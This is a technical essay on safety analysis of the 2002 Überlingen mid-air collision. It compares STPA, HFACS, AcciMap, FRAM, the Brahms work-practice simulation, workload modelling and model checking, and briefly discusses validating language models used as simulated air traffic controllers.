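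STPA also produces scenarios unrelated to the accident being studied. For example, TCAS gives no RAs close to the ground, to avoid disturbing landings. Leveson points out that if a pilot restarts TCAS in flight and its height defaults to zero, it will give no RAs until it has read its own altimeter. Meanwhile, the pilot may think it is fully working. The remedy is to make the starting value "unknown".

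### Three requirements with time limits

STPA's examples often contain phrases such as "within TBD seconds", where TBD means "to be determined". A reconstruction helps to fill in the number. The scenarios above lead to three requirements:

1. Within 3 seconds of an RA, the screen of the responsible controller must show which aircraft has received it and in which direction. If the link fails, the screen must show that within 10 seconds.
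2. When an RA contradicts a controller's instruction, the crew must begin to follow the RA within 5 seconds and continue until TCAS announces that the conflict is over, unless this would endanger the flight.
3. If one aircraft is still moving against its RA 20 seconds before the closest approach, and the predicted vertical gap is below 300 feet, TCAS must reverse both RAs within 5 seconds.

The limits are illustrative, but each has a reason. The controller began his second order 7 seconds after the RAs. If the display had taken the full 3 seconds to show them, he would have had 4 seconds to notice and hold back. That is very little time, and only a test with controllers can show whether it is enough. The requirement also rules out some designs. If the RA were sent with the radar signal and the screen updated every 12 seconds, the RA would appear within 3 seconds only about one time in four.

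TCAS's designers assume that a pilot takes five seconds to react to a first RA, and the Boeing's captain took about two. The 10-second limit for a failed link is a judgement about how long a controller can safely trust a blank screen.

The third limit comes from the physics. Suppose that both aircraft are descending through the same height when the RAs reverse, the Boeing at 25 feet per second and the Tupolev at 32. The Boeing's pilot takes 2.5 seconds to react, which costs about 62 feet. Turning the descent into an equally fast climb takes another 4.4 seconds at about a third of the acceleration of gravity and ends at the height where the turn began. If the Tupolev keeps descending, the gap in feet $t$ seconds after the reversal is

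$$g(t) \approx 32t + 25(t - 6.9) - 62 \approx 57t - 235 \qquad (t > 6.9)$$

It reaches 300 feet after about 9.4 seconds. A reversal at least 15 seconds before the closest approach therefore leaves more than 5 seconds for a slow reaction or for an aircraft that was descending faster.

The 2002 arrangement fails all three requirements. There was no link to the controller, the Tupolev's crew did not follow their RA to climb, and TCAS strengthened both RAs instead of reversing them.

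### People who could have acted

Some of the missing checks at Zurich were people. Clancey and colleagues examine "what if" scenarios for the Zurich control room. The facts from the BFU, with one addition from Harris and Li, show how many people besides the controller could have changed the outcome:

| Who | What they could have done | Why it did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Resting controller | Handled the Airbus | Did not know about it; beyond calling distance |
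| Stand-by controller and system manager | Come in to help | On call, but nobody called them |
| Technicians | Told the controller that the optical STCA was off | Written instructions did not state it explicitly |
| Managers | Kept two controllers at their desks | Had tolerated the night-time practice for years |
| Karlsruhe controllers | Warned the crews by radio | Rules required them to reach Zurich first |

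The Karlsruhe controllers knew of the danger but lacked the authority to act on it, while the resting controller was qualified to act but didn't know of the danger. Adding a third controller to the rest area or a second alert at Karlsruhe would not have fixed either problem. The managers, by contrast, had the authority and had long known about the practice.

Leveson describes two ways that divided responsibility can fail. At a boundary between two areas, each side may assume the other is in charge, so nobody acts. Before the loss of a Milstar military satellite, for example, nobody tested the rocket's software with the data it would use in flight, because everyone thought somebody else was doing it. Where two areas overlap, both sides act and may contradict each other. In the Zurich case, a boundary problem in the control room and an overlap problem in the Tupolev's cockpit occurred within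 the same few minutes.

An analyst can look for missing checks and overlapping authority in the list of responsibilities that STPA already requires. For each responsibility, Leveson and Thomas work out what its holder must know, and then what feedback would provide that knowledge. With little extra work, the analyst can also record whether the holder has the authority, means and time to act. If any of these is missing, the check is missing too, even if the organisation chart assigns the responsibility to someone. If two people have authority to command the same thing, they need a rule about whose command prevails, and each needs a way to find out that the other has acted.

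### When checks fail together

STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even when a backup exists, because the backup may not work. This keeps analysts from trusting backups too much, but it does not show how much a backup reduces risk.

The usual estimate multiplies probabilities. If a controller misses 10% of conflicts and an automatic alert also misses 10%, the two together miss 1%, provided that their failures are independent. But suppose that one fifth of each check's failures come from a common cause, such as maintenance that takes away both the controller's flight-plan data and his alert. Let $p$ be the probability that one check misses and $\beta$ the shared fraction. Then approximately

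$$P_{\text{both miss}} = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.02 + 0.08^2 = 0.0264$$

The pair misses about 2.6% of conflicts, or one in 38 instead of one in 100. Three quarters of those misses come from the common cause. Adding a third check with the same weakness would reduce the miss rate only to about 2.05%, while halving the shared failures of the original two would reduce it to about 1.6%.

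At Zurich, the technicians' work disabled three nominally separate checks: the optical STCA, the automatic matching of aircraft to flight plans, and the main telephone line by which Karlsruhe could have warned the controller. In a common-cause review, reviewers would list every check that a planned job affects and determine what would remain if all of them were lost at once.

The multiplication also assumes that a second check can only help. *Why major accidents are not due to random failures*, an article by the risk consultancy DNV, presents air traffic control and TCAS as two independent barriers whose conflicting advice led to the collision. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, radar control spread from the 1950s, and the earliest TCAS followed in the 1980s to reduce the remaining risk. TCAS shares so little with ground equipment that it keeps working when that equipment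 fails, but this independence also contributed to the collision because it left the controller unaware of what advice TCAS was giving the crews.

The sum needs a separate term for this. With the numbers above, both checks act in about 83% of conflicts. If they contradicted and defeated each other in 1% of those cases (an invented figure), that would add 0.8 percentage points to the 2.6%. Making each check more reliable would slightly increase this part of the risk, because both would act in more conflicts.

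### What other methods bring out

HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, sorts the causes of an accident into four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. It was built for US naval aviation and is based on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which accidents happen when holes in several layers of defence line up. Because the categories are fixed, investigators can compare hundreds of accidents and find recurring causes, such as poor supervision.

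Harris and Li argue that HFACS fits a navy better than an airline, because a navy owns its aircraft and airfields and trains its own people. HFACS lets outside influences enter only at the top, through the organisation. But at Überlingen, a Swiss controller gave a false traffic position directly to a Russian crew. Harris and Li's extended version analyses each organisation separately and uses STAMP's control flaws to explain the connections between them.

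AcciMap comes from Jens Rasmussen's work on risk in society. The analyst draws one diagram with government at the top, then regulators, company, management and staff, and links decisions on each level to their effects below. The method suits the night shift at Zurich well because the diagram can connect years of tolerated practice to an unstaffed workstation. Leveson objects that the model still uses chains of events on each level and that the choice of factors is still arbitrary. She found the same weakness in her own earlier model of this type when she applied it to eight aerospace accidents.

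FRAM, Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method, starts from normal work. The analyst describes each function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control, and then asks how ordinary variations could combine. A late acknowledgement, a busy radio frequency and a delayed Airbus are each unremarkable on their own. FRAM is good for showing how such variations combine, but the analyst must still decide which one to limit and by how much.

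| Method | Brings out | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| HFACS | Patterns across many accidents | Order of events; effects between organisations |
| AcciMap | How distant decisions shape the work | Feedback loops; a rule for what to include |
| FRAM | How normal variations combine | A clear limit to turn into a requirement |
| CAST and STPA | Missing feedback and conflicting commands | How likely a scenario is; why people decide as they do |

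The last entry reflects Harris and Li's criticism that STAMP treats people too mechanically by attributing human error largely to a wrong mental model. The Tupolev's commander had heard about the RA and still followed the controller. More feedback about TCAS might not have changed his mind, but simulator practice might have.

Analysts now apply STPA to machines that make more of their own decisions, such as the autonomous work machine in Berger's *STPA Guide*. For AI that shares a task with a person, *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) separates conflicts of observation, interpretation and action, a useful distinction when writing scenarios. Wen also proposes formulas for the risk of such conflicts but does not test them on data. He suggests that a third person could settle a dispute, which would not have worked at Überlingen because there was no time to ask anyone.

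### Whether different analysts find the same gaps

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They give no figures, and they were assessing a method they had developed themselves. Leveson was also assessing her own work when she judged her TCAS analysis more complete than a high-quality fault tree, a diagram of failures that could combine to cause an accident, which the research organisation MITRE had made for the FAA. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better, since somebody has to work through every item.

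Blind tests are more convincing because analysts can't rely on hindsight. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mention one by EPRI, an electricity research institute, that tested which methods could identify an accident in a system that injects coolant into a nuclear reactor. Leveson and Thomas report that in some cases where analysts had not been told about an accident, only STPA found its cause. These results don't show whether the method or the analysts' skill made the difference.

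To separate the two, several teams have to analyse the same system independently. For a method with fixed categories, raw agreement can mislead. Suppose that two analysts read 100 accident reports and each finds poor supervision in 10, but only 5 of those are the same reports. They agree on 90 reports out of 100, which sounds excellent. By chance alone they would agree on 82, because both usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

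$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these analysts agree only moderately. The statistical links between HFACS levels that Harris and Li cite in its favour don't show whether analysts agree, because supervision and pilot error may be correlated across many accidents even if two analysts often disagree about a particular one. Harris and Li class the controller's error as both a skill-based error and a decision error, which shows that the categories leave a lot of room for judgment.

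STPA and CAST have no fixed list of answers, so anyone comparing two teams' results has to first decide which findings mean the same thing. If one team finds 20 scenarios and another finds 25, with 10 in common, they share 10 of 35, or 29%. For safety, that is a reason to use two teams and keep all 35 scenarios.

The scenario step probably depends most on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A fixed structure should make results easier to compare, but two analysts using the same form can still miss the same thing.

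### What changed after 2002

The second requirement above is close to the first rule adopted. In October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow an RA whatever a controller tells them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, then changed its procedures to say that pilots must follow the RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre against it.

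This closes the gap in the rules, but a rule works only if crews follow it under pressure. The Tupolev crew's manual already prohibited manoeuvres against an RA. Under the new wording, crews can no longer justify following the controller instead of the RA, but a crew with no practice may still obey a controller who sounds urgent and certain.

The improved reversal logic of TCAS version 7.1 corresponds to the third requirement. It protects people even if a crew disobeys, and engineers can test it thousands of times on a computer. Leveson wrote in 2004 that she and her students had built an executable model of TCAS, and that the FAA had used it for ten years to evaluate every change before introducing it. Engineers can use such a model to check whether a reversal comes in time, but not to predict what the controller will say next, because it covers only TCAS.

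The first requirement has made the slowest progress. The BFU recommended developing an "RA downlink", which would send RAs to controllers automatically, but Clancey and colleagues still described it as a proposal in 2013. The downlink would fill the empty row in the control diagram but create a new problem of authority. Under the guidance they quote, a controller must leave an aircraft alone once the pilot has reported an RA. If an RA appears on the screen before the pilot has reported it, the controller may think the crew is busy obeying TCAS, or that it is ignoring TCAS and needs help. Controllers would need a rule for this situation, and the safer rule is probably to say nothing to the crew.

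## Simulating how people and automation work together

A control diagram shows a display of RAs as just another arrow. How a busy controller would respond to the display depends on which screen he is facing, what he is already doing and how many seconds he has left. A *work practice simulation* is a computer model that represents the people, equipment and rooms and plays out these details in order, so that an analyst can change the work system and see the effects.

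Brahms is a language for building such models. In *Brahms*, Sierhuis, Clancey and van Hoof trace it to the early 1990s, when they found that workflow software could show only how work was supposed to flow, not how people did several jobs at once or helped each other informally. Clancey's team at NASA later used Brahms to build the Generalized Überlingen Model. Clancey (2014) writes in *Simulating Cognitive Complexity in Work Systems* that the model can simulate many scenarios besides the accident on the night of 1 July 2002, because every component has a normal behaviour and the analyst can make it fail.

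### The parts of a Brahms model

| Term | Meaning | Example from the Überlingen model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A simulated person | The Zurich controller |
| Object | A tool, machine or document | Radar display, flight strip, TCAS |
| Fact | Something true in the simulated world | The two aircraft are 24 nautical miles apart |
| Belief | What an agent or object takes to be true | The controller believes that they are in conflict |
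| Activity | Something that takes time in a particular place | Reading the radar display |
| Workframe | A conditional action: given certain beliefs, carry out these activities | If there is a conflict, radio one of the crews |
| Thoughtframe | A conditional inference: given certain beliefs, form another | If two crossing aircraft are too close, conclude that there is a conflict |

Keeping facts separate from beliefs lets a simulated person be wrong. For example, the optical STCA can be off while the controller believes it is on, and he will act on that belief.

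Each workframe can have a priority, so an urgent job interrupts a routine one. Many activities have a minimum and a maximum duration, and the program picks a length at random between them. Each run of the same scenario therefore produces its own trace, or complete sequence of events.

### How the simulated controller notices a conflict

Reading the radar is the most important controller activity in this model, but Clancey and colleagues give it the lowest priority, 5. In effect, the simulated controller looks for conflicts when he has nothing else to do. Handling other flights has a priority of 10, a landing aircraft 40, a pilot's report of an RA 50, a crew calling in on arrival 60, and resolving a known conflict 100.

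When he looks, the display calculates which aircraft are on crossing paths and how far apart they are, and passes the results to him as beliefs. The model represents only when he looks, for how long, and what he can learn, not how his eyes search the screen.

If the optical STCA is working, the display also gives him the belief that the two aircraft are in conflict, 120 seconds before they come within 6.5 nautical miles and 1,500 feet of each other. If it is off, he has to work this out through a thoughtframe. He concludes that there is a conflict only if he is at the display, he knows that the nearest aircraft is on a crossing path, and both distances are below his own thresholds of 25 nautical miles and 1,500 feet.

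That belief triggers a workframe in which the controller picks the aircraft further north, compares its current height with the next height on its flight strip, and tells the crew to descend if the next height is lower. The Tupolev's next height is lower, so he tells its crew to descend.

The 25-mile threshold strongly affects whether the simulated aircraft collide. Clancey and colleagues first set it to 65 miles, and the simulated controller prevented the collision by acting as soon as the Tupolev's crew called in, when the aircraft were 64 miles apart. But the real controller had testified that he did not consider the approach crucial at that point, so the researchers chose a value between 30 miles, where both aircraft were first visible on the second workstation's screen, and 20 miles, which the BFU considered the last point for a normal correction. The choice is reasonable, but the number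 comes from the accident that the model is meant to explain.

### Giving the controller enough to do

An early version of the model left out most of the other traffic, so the simulated controller had far more time to watch the screen than the real one. To correct this, Clancey and colleagues went back to the radio transcript. In 616 seconds before the Tupolev's crew called, the controller had 18 conversations with or about flights. Including the time to read the radar, these took 497 seconds, or about 48 seconds of every minute.

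Instead of modelling the 13 missing flights one by one, the modellers added a single activity, "handling other flights", that takes up 48 seconds of each minute. This kept the simulated controller so busy that he rarely noticed the conflict. A real controller dealing with other flights is at least looking at the screen, but in the model this activity shut out everything else.

They fixed this with another shortcut. When the simulated TCAS gives its traffic advisory (TA), the model also creates a visible sign of the conflict at the main workstation. If the controller is there, he notices it and interrupts what he is doing. The real TCAS sends nothing to the ground. The sign represents an assumption that anyone at the screen would notice two aircraft so close together, and the TCAS part of the program already calculated how close they were. In the simulation, therefore, the TA prompts the controller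 to act, which affects how to read the results below.

### Switching components between working and failed

In the basic configuration, two controllers are on duty and all the equipment works. The analyst makes a scenario by changing some of the starting facts and beliefs. Six factors have two settings each: one or two controllers, TCAS on or off, the Tupolev's crew following TCAS or not, the radar and STCA normal or degraded, the Airbus present or absent, and the telephones working or not.

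Six such factors give $2^6 = 64$ combinations. If TCAS is off, it makes no difference whether the crew would have followed it, which removes 16 and leaves 48. Clancey and colleagues ran only a few of these, plus a "null" case with neither controllers nor TCAS, which confirmed that the flight paths really did lead to a collision. Some of the outcomes:

| Controllers | Equipment and crew | Collision? |
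|---|---|---|
| Two | Everything works | No; the controller notices before any TA |
| Two | Telephones out, radar and STCA degraded, crew does not follow TCAS | No; the order comes early enough |
| One | Telephones out, radar and STCA normal | No; STCA makes up for the distraction |
| One | Telephones out, radar and STCA degraded, crew follows TCAS | No |
| One | The same, but with no TCAS | Yes; the order comes too late |
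| One | As in 2002 | Depends on when the controller speaks |

The second row suggests that a second controller can compensate for all the degraded equipment at once. This fits the BFU's account, but it is to be expected because the modellers built the second controller to do the job properly.

A single "yes" or "no" for a scenario can hide differences between runs, because the timing varies. The row without TCAS seems to contradict the BFU's judgment that the controller's late order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had issued no advisories. But in other runs that Clancey and colleagues report, the Boeing received no RA, stayed level and passed safely above the descending Tupolev.

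Switching components off can also test the model by exposing hidden dependences. When the modellers first removed TCAS from a simulated aircraft, the aircraft flew through the collision and continued on its route, because the code that detected collisions was inside TCAS. They solved this by leaving the simulated TCAS in place and silencing it.

Most failures in the model are all-or-nothing; for example, the telephones either work or they don't. On the real night, the main telephones came back without the controller knowing. To represent this, an analyst would have to add the time of the repair and, separately, the controller's belief about whether the telephones were working.

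### The ten published runs

Clancey and colleagues then focused on the 2002 scenario and published ten runs of it, leaving out a few in which the aircraft were not on a collision course. Rungta and colleagues report the same ten. The table lists the runs by when the controller began to speak. Times are in seconds relative to the RA, so −8 means eight seconds before it, and were calculated from the published clock times.

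| Run | Order to the Tupolev begins | Tupolev's autopilot off | TCAS tells the Boeing to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −70 | −62 | Climb | No collision |
| 1 | −62 | −54 | Climb | No collision |
| 2 | −42 | −34 | Climb | No collision |
| 9 | −13 | −5 | Descend | Miss by over 200 feet |
| 5 | −8 | 0 | Descend | Collision |
| 8 | −8 | 0 | Descend | Collision |
| 4 | −6 | +5 | Descend | Miss by just over 100 feet |
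| 7 | −4 | +4 | Descend | Miss by just over 100 feet |
| 6 | +12 | +22 | Descend | Miss by over 600 feet |
| 10 | +16 | +25 | Descend | Miss by over 600 feet |

In runs 1, 2 and 3, the controller spoke before the traffic advisory. By the time of the resolution advisory, the Tupolev and the Boeing were already 270 to 534 feet apart vertically, so TCAS took the Tupolev's descent into account and told the Boeing to climb.

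In runs 6 and 10, the controller spoke after the TCAS resolution advisory. The Boeing was already descending. The scenario has the Tupolev's crew ignore TCAS, so they flew level until the controller's instruction came. That instruction was wrong, but it came too late to do any harm.

The other five orders came between the TA and the RA. Two ended in a collision, defined in the model as the aircraft crossing less than 100 feet apart in height. Two of the three misses were too narrow to call safe.

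### Why the seconds before the RA are dangerous

An order in this interval starts the Tupolev's descent too late for TCAS to account for it in the RA, but before the Boeing has time to get out of the way. If the Tupolev is still level and slightly above the Boeing when TCAS issues the RA, the Boeing is directed to descend, and both aircraft go down together. Clancey therefore considers the work system especially vulnerable to an order in these few seconds.

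The table also gives a rough idea of how wide the dangerous window is. In both collisions, the Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot at the moment of the RA and the Boeing's crew did so two seconds later. Both aircraft descend at about 30 feet per second, so if the Tupolev starts one second earlier or later, the gap changes by about 30 feet. It takes a little over three seconds to change it by 100 feet. The simulated crew needs about nine seconds from the start of the order to switch off the autopilot, so the orders that lead to a collision begin at about

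$$t_{\text{order}} \approx t_{\text{RA}} - 9 \pm 3 \text{ seconds}$$

That window runs from 12 to 6 seconds before the RA and lies almost entirely within the gap between TA and RA, which lasted 10 to 18 seconds in these runs. The real crew reacted about two seconds faster, which moves the middle of the window to seven seconds before the RA. The real controller began to speak exactly then, but this is weak confirmation because the modellers copied both aircraft's descents from the accident.

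By this calculation, even an RA display with no delay would appear after the dangerous order had begun, so it couldn't have prevented that order. It could still stop the controller from repeating the order. In all ten runs he, like the real controller, tells the Tupolev's crew to hurry their descent because they have not acknowledged him. A trial of the display would therefore need to test whether the controller stays silent and, if he does, whether the crew then switches to following TCAS.

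### How the modellers made the runs resemble the accident

Before these ten runs, Clancey and colleagues had run an earlier version of the scenario 100 times and got 19 collisions. In some of the other 81 runs, the aircraft reached the crossing point at different times. When they examined ten runs in which the aircraft were on a collision course, they found that the controller never spoke between the TA and the RA.

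Some of the timings also looked wrong. In one case the Boeing was told to descend while the Tupolev flew level, and they still collided 18 seconds later. A comparison with the BFU's records turned up several causes. Telephone and radio calls lasted 2 to 4 seconds when the real ones took 20 to 30. The simulated TCAS gave its TA about 15 seconds too early, because it did not calculate the closing speed from the angle between the flight paths. For two aircraft in level flight with speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ and an angle $A$ between their paths, the corrected model uses

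$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 - 2 v_1 v_2 \cos A}}$$

In the model, the aircraft fly at 470 and 463 knots and converge at an angle of 92 degrees. Their closing speed is about 671 knots, so a TA at 48 seconds occurs when they are 8.95 nautical miles apart. The real TA occurred at 9.94 nautical miles, mainly because the real aircraft were flying faster.

Those changes corrected errors. Others removed variation that the modellers did not want:

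- They restricted the departure times and removed the variation in flying time, so that the aircraft would meet.
- They adjusted the flights so that the Tupolev would usually arrive slightly higher than the Boeing and TCAS would tell the Boeing to descend.
- They had the controller choose the aircraft further north, which is the Tupolev.
- They replaced the pilots' control of the descent with the actual descent rates from the BFU report.

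The controller spoke between the TA and the RA in three out of ten runs after the first changes, and in five in the published set. The sign of a conflict that appears with each TA probably accounts for some of this increase, since it prompts a controller at the main workstation to speak during those seconds.

Narrowing the model in this way made sense because the modellers wanted to understand how the controller's timing affected the outcome, and they would learn little about that from a run in which the Boeing arrived 200 feet higher. They also avoided writing a rule to "call the Tupolev", so the same rules work with other flights. But fixing the descents guaranteed a collision whenever both crews received the order to descend at about the same relative times as in 2002, so the model can't be evidence that those descents were likely.

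For this reason, two collisions in ten runs does not mean that such a night has a 20% chance of a collision. The runs start with two aircraft on course to collide, a missing controller and a crew that will disobey TCAS, and the figure doesn't account for how rarely these conditions occur together. The program also draws durations from ranges that the modellers chose, partly to match the accident. When Rungta and colleagues searched the model more systematically, about a third of the traces ended in a collision, but that is a share of the combinations they tried, which are not equally likely in real life.

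Even if all the durations were realistic, ten runs would be too few to estimate the collision rate reliably. Two collisions in ten independent runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, at the 95% confidence level. The runs are better evidence about order and timing. They show that a difference of a few seconds can decide the outcome, and in which direction.

### Where the simulation departs from the real night

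The ten runs reproduce the last 40 seconds well. The aircraft were on average 6.96 nautical miles apart at the RA, compared with 7.11 in 2002. In the two runs that ended in a collision, it came 34 and 35 seconds after the RA, compared with 36 in 2002. Much of this agreement follows from the inputs, such as the published TCAS thresholds and the copied descents.

The simulation fits the minutes before that less well, and its controller reaches the right moment through a different sequence of events. The real Airbus crew first called Zurich more than four and a half minutes before the TA. In nine of the ten runs, the simulated crew called about 40 to 95 seconds before the TA, and in the tenth they called after it. The simulated controller always finished with the Airbus after the RA, whereas just before the TA the real controller had told the crew to contact Friedrichshafen directly.

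This weakens one of the conclusions. Clancey and colleagues observe that if the Airbus's crew call a minute or less before the TA, the controller does not act until after it. Four runs fit that description to within a second. In five others, the call came 83 to 95 seconds before the TA, and the controller acted before the TA in two and after it in three. The timing of the call clearly matters, but ten runs are too few to establish a cutoff.

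The simulated people are also too capable in some ways. The controller understands every call he hears from the other workstation, even while he is talking to someone else, whereas the real one had to ask the Tupolev's crew to repeat their first call. But agents in Brahms can't act while they are listening. The real Tupolev crew switched off the autopilot before the controller had finished speaking, so the modellers had to shorten his order to let the simulated crew react in time.

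The analyst sets in advance whether the simulated crew follows TCAS. Clancey and colleagues cite a study, reported by Kuchar and Drumm, in which 24% of pilots manoeuvred against TCAS. If the simulated crew is set to ignore TCAS, it flies level when the controller gives no order. The real crew might well have climbed, since more than one of them had understood the RA. Only trials with real crews can show how often people would climb in that situation.

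### What it would take to validate the simulated people

Clancey and colleagues verified part of the model by comparing the timings of its runs with the BFU's report and the radio transcript. This uncovered errors, including a mistake in calculating tau that made the alerts come too late. But they checked only the 2002 scenario this closely, so the comparison does not show that the whole program does what its designers intended. Validation is even harder, because a program without errors can still simulate a controller who behaves unlike any real one.

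Sierhuis and colleagues call Brahms a validated tool based on an earlier project, in which modellers simulated Apollo astronauts working on the Moon and compared the results with video, voice transcripts and written procedures. That comparison is reasonable evidence that the Brahms language can represent observed work, but not that a controller in Zurich would act at 25 miles.

The NASA team had no observations of Zurich's controllers at work, so they relied on the accident documents and their own judgement. Their simulated controller tries the telephone three times, then asks his assistant for another number. An air traffic controller who reviewed the case with them thought that one failed call should have been enough to establish that the telephone was not working. That may be right as advice, but the real controller gave up only after seven failed attempts, so asking an expert how the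 job should be done is a poor substitute for watching people do it.

Observers would need to collect evidence on at least the following:

| Assumption in the model | Basis | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| The controller acts on conflicts closer than 25 miles | The accident itself | The distance at which different controllers first act, over many ordinary conflicts |
| Anyone at the main screen notices a conflict once there is a TA | A modelling shortcut | How often a controller busy with other crews overlooks two converging aircraft |
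| He calls the aircraft further north | A guess that he reads the screen from top to bottom | Which aircraft controllers choose, and the reasons they give |
| He tries the telephone three times before asking for help | Records of one night | What controllers do when a line fails |
| Other flights take 48 seconds of each minute | About ten minutes of transcript | How the load varies between nights and between controllers |

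Observers could collect most of this evidence without waiting for an accident. Controllers separate converging aircraft every day, so there would be hundreds of cases to record. The modellers could use half of the observed nights to set the thresholds and durations, then test whether the model predicts what happened on the other half. A good fit would prove little if they had used all the nights to adjust the model.

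The practice that mattered most may be the hardest to observe. A night shift that breaks the rules by sending one controller to rest may well keep both at their desks while a researcher is sitting behind them. Long stays help, because people cannot keep up their best behaviour for weeks. Records that the centre already makes, such as radio recordings and telephone logs, also help.

### Measuring workload and who does what

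Work Models that Compute (WMC), a framework by Amy Pritchett, Karen Feigh and colleagues, starts from the work instead of the people. The analyst lists the actions a job requires and the information each action reads or changes, then assigns each action to a person or a machine. To compare two ways of dividing the work, the analyst changes the assignments and runs the simulation again. The results include how much work each person has at each moment, and which actions one party carries out while another is responsible for them. For example, a pilot who remains responsible for something the automation does has to monitor it, which adds to the pilot's work.

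Clancey and colleagues took a WMC model of an aircraft's descent, rewrote it in Brahms and adapted it so that its agents could switch between tasks. The two approaches are suited to different questions about the night in Zurich. Other flights took 48 seconds of the controller's time each minute, and the Brahms model allows 30 seconds for each attempt to telephone Friedrichshafen, so a minute with one attempt contains 78 seconds of work. A workload measure would flag this even if no aircraft were converging. If the assistant made the calls instead, the controller would have about 12 seconds of each minute left for the radar. The workload figure cannot show what would happen in those 12 seconds, such as whether he would be at the right screen. The analyst needs Brahms for that, because it represents places, beliefs and interruptions.

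A design team could sensibly estimate workload first, to rule out arrangements that leave nobody with time to look, and then build a detailed simulation of the few that remain. Both methods depend on realistic durations. If a telephone call takes 3 seconds in the model and 25 in the control room, both the workload estimate and the simulation will be wrong.

### Language models as simulated operators

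An analyst could also use a language model to play the controller. The model would read a description of the screen and the radio calls and produce the controller's next action, so the analyst wouldn't have to write a workframe for every situation. The model could also produce hurried or ambiguous speech, which fixed rules leave out.

Trusting such an operator requires the same evidence as trusting a Brahms agent, but that evidence is harder to get. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of Überlingen, so sensible behaviour in that scenario may only reflect what was written about the accident. A fair test would use unpublished incidents, or change the places, times and directions until the case is unrecognisable. Timing is also a problem, because a few seconds decided the outcome of this accident and the time a computer takes to generate a reply is unrelated to how long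 a person takes to notice and speak. The analyst would have to add those delays from observations of people.

Fluent answers are also a risk, because a reviewer may accept a simulated controller who sounds right. A better test compares the distributions of real and simulated controllers' behavior in how often they miss the same conflict, how late they act, and which mistakes they make. If 5 of 50 real controllers overlook two converging aircraft and the language model never does, the model is a poor stand-in for them.

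## Checking all possible sequences of events

Simulation can reveal a possible collision, but ten runs without one don't rule it out, because the eleventh may end in one. *Model checking* automatically searches a model's possible behaviours for any that break a stated property. Engineers use it mostly on computer hardware and software, where two processes that work correctly on their own may block each other if their steps happen in an unlucky order. Controllers, pilots and TCAS can interfere with each other for the same reason, so researchers have extended the method to models that include people.

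### States, transitions and properties

A *state* is the value of every variable in the model at one moment, such as "conflict present, alert silent, controller busy". A *transition* is a step from one state to another that the rules allow. Where the rules allow several, a simulation picks one, while a model checker tries them all. A *property* is a statement that should be true of every trace. When the search finds a trace that breaks the property, the program prints the trace's steps as a *counterexample*. If the search covers everything and finds none, it has proved that the model has the property.

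Analysts write properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, lists the usual ones. $G\,p$ means that $p$ is true in every state from now on, $F\,p$ that it is true at some point, and $X\,p$ that it is true in the next state. The simplest safety property for two aircraft is that they never collide:

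$$G\,\neg\,\text{collision}$$

A more useful property for a control room is that a correcting action follows every conflict within 30 seconds:

$$G\,(\text{conflict} \rightarrow F_{\le 30\,\text{s}}\ \text{correction})$$

Without the time limit, a correction an hour after the collision would satisfy this property. Basic temporal logic counts steps, not seconds, but if each step lasts 10 seconds, an analyst can express the limit with three nested $X$ operators, which require a correction now or in one of the next three states.

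The second property is also true of a model in which no conflict ever arises, so an analyst should first check that at least one trace contains a conflict. Some early runs of the Überlingen model had no conflict because the aircraft reached the crossing point at different times.

### A toy model with a counterexample

Suppose that a conflict begins at time 0, each step lasts 10 seconds, and the model has three rules:

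- The alert either works or has failed. If it works, it sounds after 10 seconds, and the controller drops whatever he is doing and corrects the conflict 10 seconds later.
- The controller is either free or has 10 or 20 seconds of a job left. If he is free, he sees the conflict on his screen and corrects it 10 seconds later.
- When a job ends, the controller either becomes free or immediately starts another job of 10 or 20 seconds.

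A designer might argue that the 30-second property holds even without the alert. No job lasts more than 20 seconds, so the controller will be looking at the screen by then and will correct the conflict by 30 seconds. A search of the model finds this counterexample:

| Time | Alert | Controller | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Failed | On the telephone, 20 seconds left | Begins |
| 10 s | Silent | On the telephone, 10 seconds left | Not corrected |
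| 20 s | Silent | Ends the call and starts a 20-second job for another crew | Not corrected |
| 30 s | Silent | Still working for the other crew, 10 seconds left | Not corrected; the deadline has passed |

Each job was short enough on its own, but the designer had overlooked that the controller could go from one job to the next without looking at the screen. If a new rule requires the controller to look at the screen after every job, the model has only six traces, one for each starting state. All six meet the deadline, with the slowest correction coming at exactly 30 seconds.

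### Searching the Überlingen model

The Überlingen model is far too large to search by hand, and the Brahms language was not designed for model checking. *A Formal Semantics for Brahms*, by Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues, gave the first mathematical definition of what a Brahms program does at each step. An earlier checker supported only part of the language and kept every state in memory, so a large model can exhaust the available memory. Rungta and colleagues therefore modified the Brahms simulator. Their scheduler records each point at which an activity could take different lengths of time, then reruns the simulation until it has tried every combination of durations. Each trace is an ordinary simulation run, except that the scheduler chooses the durations.

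Generating one trace took about 15 minutes. To limit the number of traces, Rungta and colleagues tried only the minimum, median and maximum duration of each activity. About a third of the resulting traces ended in a collision, but the researchers do not report how many they generated.

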